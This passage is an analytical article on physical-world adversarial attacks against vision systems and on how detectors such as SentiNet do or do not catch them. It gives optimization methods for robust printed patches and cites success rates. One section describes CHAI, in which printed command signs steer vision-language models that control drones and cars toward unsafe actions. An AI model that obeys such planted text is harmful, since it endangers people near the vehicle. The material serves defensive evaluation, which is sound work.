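# Detecting physical-world adversarial attacks on deep learning systems: SentiNet and its alternatives

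## How physical attacks differ from altered pixels

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a real scene, such as a printed patch, a sticker or a patterned shirt, that makes an image-recognition system misread what its camera records. The system is usually an image classifier, which gives the whole picture a single label and a confidence score (for example, "banana, 97%"), or an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box its own label and score. Both are normally deep neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using parameters, often many millions of them, learned from labelled images.

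An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical one. The classifier VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. An attack then changes each pixel value by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A person cannot see the change, but VGG-19 now labels the photograph incorrectly.

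A digital perturbation changes the pixel values themselves, which requires access to the image somewhere between the camera and the model. An attacker who can only put objects in front of the camera lacks that access and has to rely on whatever part of a pattern reaches the model. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) detects attacks by looking for features that result from this limitation.

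### The two attacks as formulas

Call the image $x$, its correct label $y$ and the classifier $f$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the digital attack as a maximization, and later work has mostly kept the form:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker can alter every pixel, but no value by more than $\epsilon$. The standard way to solve this problem is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random perturbation within the bound, computes the gradient (which way each pixel value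 should move to raise the loss), takes a small step that way, cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$, and repeats.

Computing that gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Black-box attackers often compute the perturbation on a substitute model, and it often works against the target too. The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and raises its probability instead.

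For CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, researchers conventionally set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale or about 3% of the full range. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the usual bound is 4/255. Attacks within these small bounds can still greatly reduce accuracy, even for models trained to resist them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 such models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model falls from 93.6% accuracy on clean images to 75.28% under attack. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack.

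An adversarial patch swaps the limit on size for a limit on place:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $p$ is the pattern, which can take any values. The pattern completely replaces the original picture inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged.

A perturbation bounded at 8/255 can change all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, a common input size for classifiers. It can shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps, so two neighbouring pixels that started out equal can differ by at most 16. A 64 by 64 patch covers only 4,096 pixels, or 8.2% of the image, and leaves the rest unchanged, but neighbouring pixels inside it can differ by the full 255 steps. Printing and photography reduce this local contrast, and the patch can start with about sixteen times as much of it.

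### From the printer to the model

The first loss comes from printing, because a printer reproduces only some of the colours that a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss for their own printer by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median colour error was 14.4 units, on a perceptual scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the colours were on average about 46% less vivid. A perturbation of 8 steps is small compared with these errors. A patch loses less, because the attacker can compute it from printable colours. In simulation, a patch that used only the measured colours beat one that assumed an idealized palette on three of six segmentation models (networks that label every pixel), though it did worse on two of four object detectors.

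The camera also rarely faces the print head-on, so a square pattern appears as a skewed quadrilateral whose elements do not line up with the sensor's pixels. Each pixel averages the light that falls on it, and at greater distances it covers more of the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues study a 2-metre decal of 256 by 256 pattern elements on a vehicle roof, in drone images where each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. Each pixel spans 7.17 elements in each direction, so about 51 elements merge into one colour and the whole decal occupies roughly 36 by 36 pixels. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one element to the next averages out to almost zero. Poor focus and movement blur the pattern further.

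Lighting adds shading, glare and colour shifts to a physical pattern. The camera's image signal processor, a dedicated chip, then fills in missing colours, removes noise, sharpens edges and adjusts tones, and the image is often compressed afterwards. Noise removal makes the attack harder, since a faint irregular pattern resembles sensor noise. But this processing does not reliably protect the model. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) point out in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that it can introduce or amplify adversarial patterns as well as destroy them. They computed perturbations that fool a classifier when the image passes through one camera's processor, but not when it passes through others. Their success rate against the targeted processor was 92%, so robustness measured with one camera may not hold for another.

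### Photographs of printed attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary digital perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with white-box access and three methods. The "fast" method takes one gradient step of size $\epsilon$. The "basic iterative" method takes many steps of one unit each. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. They printed the altered images next to clean copies on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, roughly head-on and in normal indoor light. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten and crop the pictures. They tested each combination of method and $\epsilon$ on 102 randomly chosen images.

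The last column of the table gives the destruction rate, which is the share of successful attack images that the model classified correctly again once they were printed and photographed. An attack counts as successful if the model classified the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly.

| Method, $\epsilon$ in steps of 255 | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of attacked prints | Accuracy on photographs of clean prints | Destruction rate |
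|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Fast, 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative, 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative, 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
| Least-likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

With 102 images per row, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the large ones are. The crude fast method at 16 lost almost none of its effect on paper. The least-likely-class method was nearly perfect on files but mostly failed on paper, and at 4 the network classified its prints about as accurately as clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues argue that the iterative methods rely on finely tuned pixel values, which the camera scrambles. In a further run that supports this explanation, they used only images on which the digital attack had already succeeded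 with at least 80% confidence, and the destruction rate for the basic iterative method at 16 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%.

They also applied single distortions in software to 1,000 images at $\epsilon = 16$. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80 to 90% of the iterative attacks. So a uniform change of light is a poor defence, and the attacks fail mainly because fine detail is lost.

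The set-up favours the attacker because the printed picture is the model's entire input, so the attacker controls every pixel, including the background. On a street, an attacker cannot control everything the camera sees. The head-on photographs also did not show what happens when the camera moves, and researchers disagreed about this. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes both a claim that changing conditions make adversarial examples harmless to a moving car and the later road-sign attacks that achieved high success rates in drive-by tests.

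Newer experiments with faint perturbations have had mixed results. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 attacked images of ballot bubbles, which a model has to classify as filled or blank. With perturbations of size 16/255, the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20 had 0% accuracy on the digital files, but 100% after the images were printed, scanned and passed through a denoising network. A third network, CaiT, went from 50% to only 54%, which is close to chance on a balanced two-class task.

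Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the 2016 printout test with six images and a ResNet-50 classifier, which got five of them right when clean. Ordinary projected gradient descent at 4/255 reduced that to zero on the files and three on paper. They then included the real printer and camera in the optimization. In each round, they printed the current version, photographed it, computed the loss on the photograph and adjusted the pixels. After twelve rounds, still at 4/255, the model got none of the six right on paper. This shows that a physical attack need not be visible, although the sample was very small and the attacker again controlled the full picture and had access to the actual equipment.

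### The turn to visible patterns

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that nobody notice. They looked for a pattern that would pull a classifier towards a chosen label $\hat y$ wherever it appeared:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

The operator $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as rotation or scaling. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over randomly drawn images, transformations and locations. Averaging over transformations, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), makes the patch work from different views. Averaging over images makes it universal, so the attacker can make it once and use it on many pictures without knowing what else will be in the scene.

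In "Adversarial Patch", Brown et al. optimized a single patch to make five ImageNet classifiers output the label "toaster". For a black-box test, they optimized a patch on four of the classifiers and tried it on the fifth. They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random positions into 400 images. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, did much worse, so the effect comes from the computed pattern and not just from covering part of the image or adding a toaster. In the best-known demonstration, VGG16 labels a tabletop scene "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% once the printed sticker is on the table.

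The evidence for printed patches is weaker than the evidence for patches added to image files. The tabletop scene is a single demonstration without a success rate, and its target, VGG16, was one of the five networks used to train the patch. The printed patch fooled a third-party phone app, a true black-box target, only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture. This may be because Brown and colleagues had not adapted the patch's colours for printing.

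"Adversarial Patch" suggests that its toaster patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things. Training therefore teaches the network to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. The paper predicts that an object detector, which reports each item separately, would label the patch a toaster and still report the other items correctly. But Shrestha and colleagues cite aerial experiments in which a patch in the background suppressed the detection of objects elsewhere. An attacker can therefore make an object detector report an object that is not there (an appearing attack) or miss one that is (a hiding attack).

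### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack produces the output the attacker wanted. It depends on what counts as an attempt. Accuracy is 36.4% in the first row of Kurakin's table, but not all of the errors can be attributed to the attack, because the model also got a fifth of the clean photographs wrong. Shrestha and colleagues count only objects that the model found in the clean picture, and then subtract the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size. This correction can be large. Against one segmentation model, the adversarial decal succeeded on 56.2% of the vehicle views and the ordinary decal on 32.6%.

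For object detectors, researchers often report average precision (AP) instead, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately the detector finds objects of one class. In a driving simulator, Xu and colleagues cut AP from 43.29 to 0 with an unrestricted patch, and to 4.22 with a patch whose pixel values could change by at most 8/255.

Evaluating a system that looks for attacks requires two further measures. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. The detection rate alone doesn't show whether the system can tell attacked inputs from clean ones, since a system that flags everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

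### What a patch leaves to detect

The properties that help a pattern survive being photographed also make it easier to detect. High contrast makes its texture unusual, and *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) lists defences that search for irregular pixel values or abnormally strong activity in the network's internal layers. A patch is also localized, meaning that it occupies a small connected part of the image, so a defender can cover that part and check whether the output changes. If the patch is universal, the defender can paste the suspect region into other images and count how often it determines the prediction, as SentiNet does. A patch strong enough to outweigh the rest of the scene should also stand out on a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each region contributed to the prediction. Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily give up these properties,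 because a region with low enough saliency to escape their detector no longer works on most images.

That argument covers only localized universal attacks, and many physical attacks are of other kinds. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a shift from flat patches to textures that cover a vehicle's whole surface, so covering the suspect region would mean covering the vehicle. An attacker can also use several patches, while most of the defences that Byrd Victorica and colleagues reviewed assume one patch per object or even per image. Other attacks don't have to be universal. Brown and colleagues mention adversarial eyeglass frames made for one attacker's face, which don't need to work on anyone else's. Visibility offers little protection either, because the same team disguised their patch as a tie-dye peace sign and kept much of its effect, and they noted that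 many systems run without a person checking the images.

Hiding attacks pose a particular problem for saliency maps. Shrestha and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, the saliency method that SentiNet also uses, to their simulated decals and found that the decals suppressed the evidence for a vehicle underneath them rather than drawing the model's attribution to themselves. A search for the most influential region could therefore miss them. It is uncertain how much this matters outside simulation, because their printed decals never succeeded. However, the printed test was small and could not rule out a true success rate as high as 13.3%, slightly above the 12.1% they measured in simulation.

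## Deciding which physical attacks a detector must catch

SentiNet relies on the attack pattern being small and connected, working in other pictures, and changing a class label. A pattern that covers a whole car may have none of these properties. A buyer therefore has to specify the threat before choosing a detector: what the attacker wants and knows, what object carries the pattern, how many patterns there can be and how large, and whether the attacker reuses them.

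### The choices and what depends on them

The attacker's goal determines what the detector can start from. SentiNet starts from a predicted label, so it suits attacks that cause a wrong label. It can also suit an appearing attack, because the fake object has a box and a label. After a successful hiding attack, the real object has no box or label, so the defender needs another starting point, such as earlier video frames or a second sensor.

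In surveillance, how long an error lasts also matters. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that these systems usually track people across frames, so hiding someone in one frame may have little effect if the tracker finds them again. Some attacks target the tracker instead and make it swap two people's identities. Many systems also pair a visible-light camera with a thermal one, and a printed pattern that works against the visible-light camera may have no effect on the thermal one.

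The size limit has to be in pixels, and an object's size in pixels depends on its distance from the camera. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ from a camera with focal length $f$ (in pixels) appears about $fW/Z$ pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20-centimetre sticker is 20 pixels wide at 10 metres and 100 pixels wide at 2 metres, where it covers 25 times the area. Certified detection depends directly on this limit, because the proof covers only patches up to a stated size and number. SentiNet also needs the region to be small, because a region that fills most of the picture will determine the label wherever someone pastes it, even if it shows an ordinary object. Several separate patches cause a different problem, since each may have little effect alone.

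Whether an attacker can reuse a pattern matters because SentiNet tests a region by pasting it into other pictures, and this test can miss a pattern that an attacker computes for a single camera view.

Attacks are stronger when the attacker knows the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen physical attacks on visual perception, eight of which need white-box access. A defender should not rely on keeping the model secret to prevent white-box attacks, because attackers can sometimes extract a model from a camera they have bought. An attacker who also knows the detector can optimize against it, so a detection rate measured on patches computed against the model alone does not apply to that attacker.

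### Stickers, eyeglass frames and projected light

Stickers on road signs are close to what SentiNet looks for. In RP2, a 2018 attack that Li and colleagues class as white-box, a few black and white stickers make a classifier misread a stop sign. The stickers are small in a street scene, but many systems crop the sign out before classifying it, so the stickers fill much more of the picture. They may also be separated by plain areas of the sign. They may not be reusable either, because the attacker computes them for a particular kind of sign and they may need the rest of that sign around them to work.

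Eyeglass frames meet every condition except reuse. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attached printed patterns to real glasses to fool face-recognition networks whose parameters they knew. They optimized each pattern over several photographs of its wearer and added loss terms that favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. In one test, the network misidentified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images. The frames may not produce the same identity when pasted onto other faces, in which case SentiNet could miss the attack.

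A projector can put a similar pattern on a sign without anyone touching it. Light can only brighten a surface, so the pattern fades in strong daylight. The attacker can also switch the pattern off, so a system can seem reliable while it is off and still fail once someone turns it on. Dela Cruz and colleagues make the same point about heated clothing that becomes active only when the wearer chooses.

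### Patterns that change a distance

Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in a left and a right image. If the point shifts by $d$ pixels between the images, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $B$ is the spacing between the cameras. A repeating pattern makes the match ambiguous, because each stripe looks like its neighbours. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels, $B$ is 0.2 metres and the true shift is 20 pixels, which puts the object 10 metres away. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels match nearly as well, and the system may report 13.3 or 8 metres.

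*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes tests on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, all of which had this weakness. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. The announcement gives no error rates, so it does not show how often the attack works.

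Other work supports the basic finding. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeating a computed texture works poorly in print, but works much better with regular gaps between the repeats, which form stripes. Its patches also fooled the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole object and blends it into the background in the depth map, so that a driving system misses the obstacle.

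SentiNet cannot be applied here, because a depth map has no class label. It is also less clear what counts as an attack, since Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, notes that the same errors occur naturally, for example with a striped fence. Her team changed the depth estimation itself. They modified a conventional algorithm to recognize repeated patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match, and they altered the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. For this threat, that seems a better approach than a detector, since it applies whether or not the stripes are an attack.

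### Signs with written commands

Some experimental robots and driving systems use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacks such systems with signs that a person can read, such as "Proceed onward". The attacker has only black-box access to the model but knows its task and standing instructions.

In the first stage of the attack, a second language model proposes short commands, is told which ones worked and builds up a list of candidates. A search procedure then tries combinations of command, letter colour and background colour on several images at once, and concentrates on the combinations that succeed most often. The wording matters more than the colours. When GPT-4o had to choose a safe rooftop for a drone, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time with optimized colours but poorly chosen words, 25.5%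 with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.75% when both were optimized.

The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen output. For these results, the researchers inserted the signs digitally, using simulator images for the landing and tracking tasks and street photographs for the driving task. The "no sign" figures are for the new images.

| Task | Model | No sign | Sign, images used to design it | Sign, new images |
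|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing site | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.75% | 71.38% |
| Choosing a landing site | InternVL | 21.88% | 66.43% | 52.22% |
| Finding a police car | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.00% | 91.00% |
| Finding a police car | InternVL | 15.00% | 92.50% | 66.50% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.08% | 81.78% | 81.92% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.08% | 54.74% | 51.25% |

The paper's introduction reports a 95.5% attack success rate for the police-car task, which is higher than either figure in its results table. InternVL often produced the attacker's output even without a sign, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that output by only about 18 percentage points on new images. In a full flight simulation, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safer roof.

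Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera. Another robot blocked the car's way, so the correct command was to stop. With GPT-4o, the command was to proceed in 4.28% of cases without a sign, 87.76% with the sign on the other robot and 92.50% with the sign beside it. With InternVL, the figures were 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14%. In one example, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the danger of a collision, followed by the sign as evidence that it was safe to move.

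These signs are small, connected and reusable. Burbano and colleagues also tested landing signs designed for a single image. Those signs succeeded 84.35% of the time on the images they were designed for and 48.44% of the time on new ones, so even they would often change the decision when a pasting test moved them to another picture. But a road worker's stop sign should also change the decision in any picture, so the test can't separate an attack from a legitimate instruction. SentiNet's saliency method also needs access to the network's internals, which providers of commercial models usually withhold. Removing all text from the image would stop the attack but also make the vehicle ignore road workers. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. They suggest several defences but did not test them.

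### RedPhys and its digital attacks

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) compares a wider range of attacks on vision-language models. Its benchmark has 832 pictures with questions about driving, robot manipulation and other physical tasks, and it tests 12 attack methods against 13 models. It counts any wrong answer as a successful attack, so the baseline for every success rate is 32.9%, the share of questions the models got wrong without an attack.

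They tested three defences that process the input before it reaches the model. PAD finds and removes patches, FreqPure filters out frequencies where perturbations tend to concentrate, and BlueSuffix cleans the image, rewrites the text prompt and adds a protective ending to it. The table shows average attack success rates on nine models for three of the attacks. FOA-Attack spreads a faint perturbation over the whole image, FigStep supplies misleading text as an extra image, and PromptInject adds an instruction to the text prompt.

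| Defence | FOA-Attack | FigStep | PromptInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 49.1% | 65.6% |
| PAD | 47.8% | 48.9% | 65.3% |
| FreqPure | 42.4% | 48.7% | 65.1% |
| BlueSuffix | 43.6% | 50.8% | 43.9% |

Despite the benchmark's name, Lou and colleagues applied every attack digitally. The most successful method, PromptInject, edits the text prompt, which an attacker at the roadside can't do, so a camera-based detector doesn't need to catch it. In a smaller test on one model, the researchers rotated, rescaled and brightened or darkened the attacked images. FigStep stayed at 47.8%, while FOA-Attack fell from 49.5% to 42.2%. This is some evidence that readable text survives a camera better than faint perturbations do, but tests on photographs of printed attacks would be stronger evidence.

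PAD's poor results are also weak evidence of how well it finds patches, because the defence comparison leaves out PhysPatch, the benchmark's only attack confined to selected regions of the picture. PhysPatch achieved 33.0%, about the same as no attack, but it could change pixel values by at most 16 steps even inside those regions, a limit that real printed patches don't have.

### Clothing and whole vehicles

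Printed clothing is usually meant to hide its wearer from object detectors. Biometric Update describes a T-shirt with a colourful rectangle from the upper chest to above the waist, which hid people 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the algorithm used to train the pattern. A tracker might still follow the wearer using the frames where the shirt fails. The frames where it works are difficult for SentiNet because they have no box around the person to examine.

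Researchers have rarely tested full-vehicle patterns carefully, partly because wrapping a car is expensive. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 in matte film printed with a pattern computed for a different car. They photographed the car outdoors facing four directions, from two distances on the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The pattern measurably affected several object detectors, but much less than in simulation. Di and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to outdoor conditions, the robustness of the detectors and the use of a pattern made for another car.

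The best-known test of 2026 targeted a camera made by Flock Safety, whose network records passing vehicles for police and other customers. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs noRecognition, a project that computes patterns to defeat such systems. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying that the project had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 detection algorithms it tried. The tests were digital, according to Fast Company Middle East (2026). The project acknowledges in Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* that no single pattern defeats all 11, so an attacker would have to know roughly which model a camera runs.

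The most detailed figures for the project's clothing are second-hand, from the hamradio.my blog post *DarkCogswell* (2026). In simulation, full-coverage garments hid people in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%) from a detector the project had extracted from the firmware of commercial cameras. The project also tests a plain black garment covering the same area and subtracts its success rate from the patterned garment's, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body.

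For the car test, Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern. Swearingen told reporters in August that the test had proved the pattern effective, but Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes less favourable results in the video. The camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen says it saves a picture only at 75% or more. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team covered the windows too.

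The test used one car and one camera, and Carscoops mentions no run with a plain wrap over the same surfaces. Covering the windows removes features that help identify a car, so the computed pattern may have contributed little. The black-garment comparison that the project uses in simulation would have helped show how much the pattern contributed.

### Evading cameras and detecting evasion

Swearingen presents the patterns as a way to opt out of tracking, and there is evidence of the harm people worry about. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes 404 Media's reporting that police have used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for particular people, not just cars. Truthout describes two Kansas police officers, one of them a chief, who used the system to spy on former partners. Few people can avoid the cameras, since Centrum.cz notes that Flock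 says more than 5,000 communities use them.

The security argument for catching adversarial clothing is that its pattern hides anyone who wears it, including burglars as well as protesters. Police use detection software to find vehicles and suspects in far more footage than people could watch. An automated search cannot find the wearer, though an investigator who knows where and when to look still can, because the camera records the scene. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that missed detections can also suppress an alarm.

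A detector that flags evasion would undo the privacy the wearer wanted, and could make that person easier to find than someone in plain clothes. It would also falsely flag people who just like bold prints. A flag is not evidence of a crime either. Centrum.cz notes, for example, that Czech law does not directly ban such a wrap on a car's bodywork, although the owner must register a colour change and keep the number plate readable. The privacy objection is much weaker for a vehicle avoiding a collision, because it can slow down when it detects a suspicious pattern without recording who is wearing it. The threat specification for a surveillance system should therefore also state what happens after a flag, who sees it and how long the record is kept.

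The table below compares each carrier with SentiNet's assumptions and includes Brown's toaster patch for reference. The entries are inferred from how the attacks work, not from running SentiNet on them.

| Carrier | Small? | Connected? | Reusable in other pictures? | Changes a class label? | What a patch detector can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster patch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The patch |
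| Stickers on a sign | Yes, except in a close crop | Often several pieces | Perhaps only on similar signs | Yes | Some or all of the stickers |
| Eyeglass frames | Yes | Yes | Not reliably; made for one face | Yes, the identity | The frames, which may pass the pasting test |
| Light projected on a sign | Yes, except in a close crop | Usually | Perhaps only on similar signs | Yes | The lit area, while the projector is on |
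| Printed shirt | No, covers much of the person | Yes | Yes, on other wearers | No, removes the box | Nothing once the box is gone |
| Whole-vehicle pattern | No | Mostly | Uncertain on other vehicles | No, removes the box | Nothing once the box is gone |
| Stripes against stereo depth | Can be | Yes | Yes | No, changes a distance | Nothing, as there is no label to trace |
| Sign with a written command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, changes a written decision | The sign, but legitimate signs behave the same way |

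## Making test attacks that survive printing, movement and changing light

A patch detector can score well on attacks that don't work. Suppose an evaluator photographs 100 scenes with a printed patch in them, and the patch changes the model's output in only 20. A detector that flags the 80 harmless cases and misses the other 20 has a detection rate of 80%, even though it missed every attack that worked. A test can also underrate a detector. SentiNet looks for a region that takes over the prediction, so it should ignore a patch that doesn't, and counting this as a miss would understate SentiNet's performance. Evaluators therefore need patches that still work after printing, from many positions and in different light, and they need to know which photographs fooled the model.

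### Optimizing over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT, the method of averaging over simulated views that Brown and colleagues later used for the toaster patch. It looks for the altered picture or surface texture $x'$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y \mid t(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

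Here $x$ is the original and $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants. $T$ is a distribution of viewing conditions, which sets how far the angle, distance, brightness and so on can vary. Each $t$ is one set of conditions drawn from it, such as a 12-degree turn in dim light, and $t(x')$ is the picture that reaches the model under those conditions. $P$ is the probability the model gives $\hat y$ for that picture. The function $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look under the same conditions, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. An attacker who doesn't mind a visible pattern can drop this term, as Brown and colleagues did.

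A case with two equally likely views, head-on and 40 degrees to the side, shows what the averaging does. Pattern A gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 head-on and 0.01 from the side. Pattern B gives it 0.60 from both. Without the visibility term, their scores are

$$A:\ \tfrac12(\ln 0.99+\ln 0.01)=-2.31\qquad B:\ \tfrac12(\ln 0.60+\ln 0.60)=-0.51$$

B has the higher score, so the optimizer selects it. B also fools the classifier from both positions, because a label with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first, while A works only head-on. The logarithm heavily penalizes a probability near zero, so even a pattern with a probability of 0.40 from both positions would score higher than A, at −0.92, although A's average probability is higher.

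The software can't average over every possible view, so at each step it estimates the average from a sample of conditions. It applies each condition to the current pattern, computes the gradients and moves the pattern in their average direction. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues included 3D rendering in the transformation. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

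EOT doesn't guarantee that an attack will work in conditions outside the range covered by $T$, and a wider range usually requires a more visible change. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation and let the brightness halve or double, but they varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. When a car approaches a sign from 40 metres to 5 metres, the distance changes by a factor of 8.

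### Smooth patterns and printable colours

Two further terms deal with what the camera and the printer do to a pattern. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used both in this objective:

$$\min_\delta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J(x_i+T_i(\delta))\big]\;+\;\lambda\,TV(\delta)\;+\;NPS(\delta)$$

Each $x_i$ is a picture of the object under different conditions, and $T_i$ fits the pattern $\delta$ to the object's position and angle in that picture. The loss $J$ is small when the attack works. The smoothness term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

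$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}|+|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}|$$

A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. If the camera is far enough away that each of its pixels covers two of these, it records the alternating row as 0.5, 0.5 and the smoother row as 0, 1. Eykholt and colleagues had previously penalized only the size of the changes, which is the same for both rows. Their patterns were pixelated and lost strength with distance. Adding a penalty on total variation increased the range at which the attack worked.

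The non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues devised for their eyeglass frames, penalizes colours that the printer can't reproduce:

$$NPS=\sum_{\hat p\in R}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

$R$ contains the colours in the pattern and $P$ the colours the printer can make. If a pattern colour matches a printable one, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. With a single colour channel and printable values of 0.1 and 0.8, a pattern value of 0.8 scores 0, and 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Athalye and colleagues instead added random colour shifts to the transformations, because their 3D printer's errors varied from one print to the next, and looked for a texture that worked despite the shifts.

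### The argument over stop signs

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether physical attacks could work on a road. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that such attacks fail when the camera moves. They cropped stop signs from 100 photographs and altered them with three digital methods to hide them from the object detector YOLO. Two were the fast and iterative methods that Kurakin and colleagues had also tested on paper. The third, L-BFGS, searches for a small change that still fools the model. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO still found the sign.

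| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

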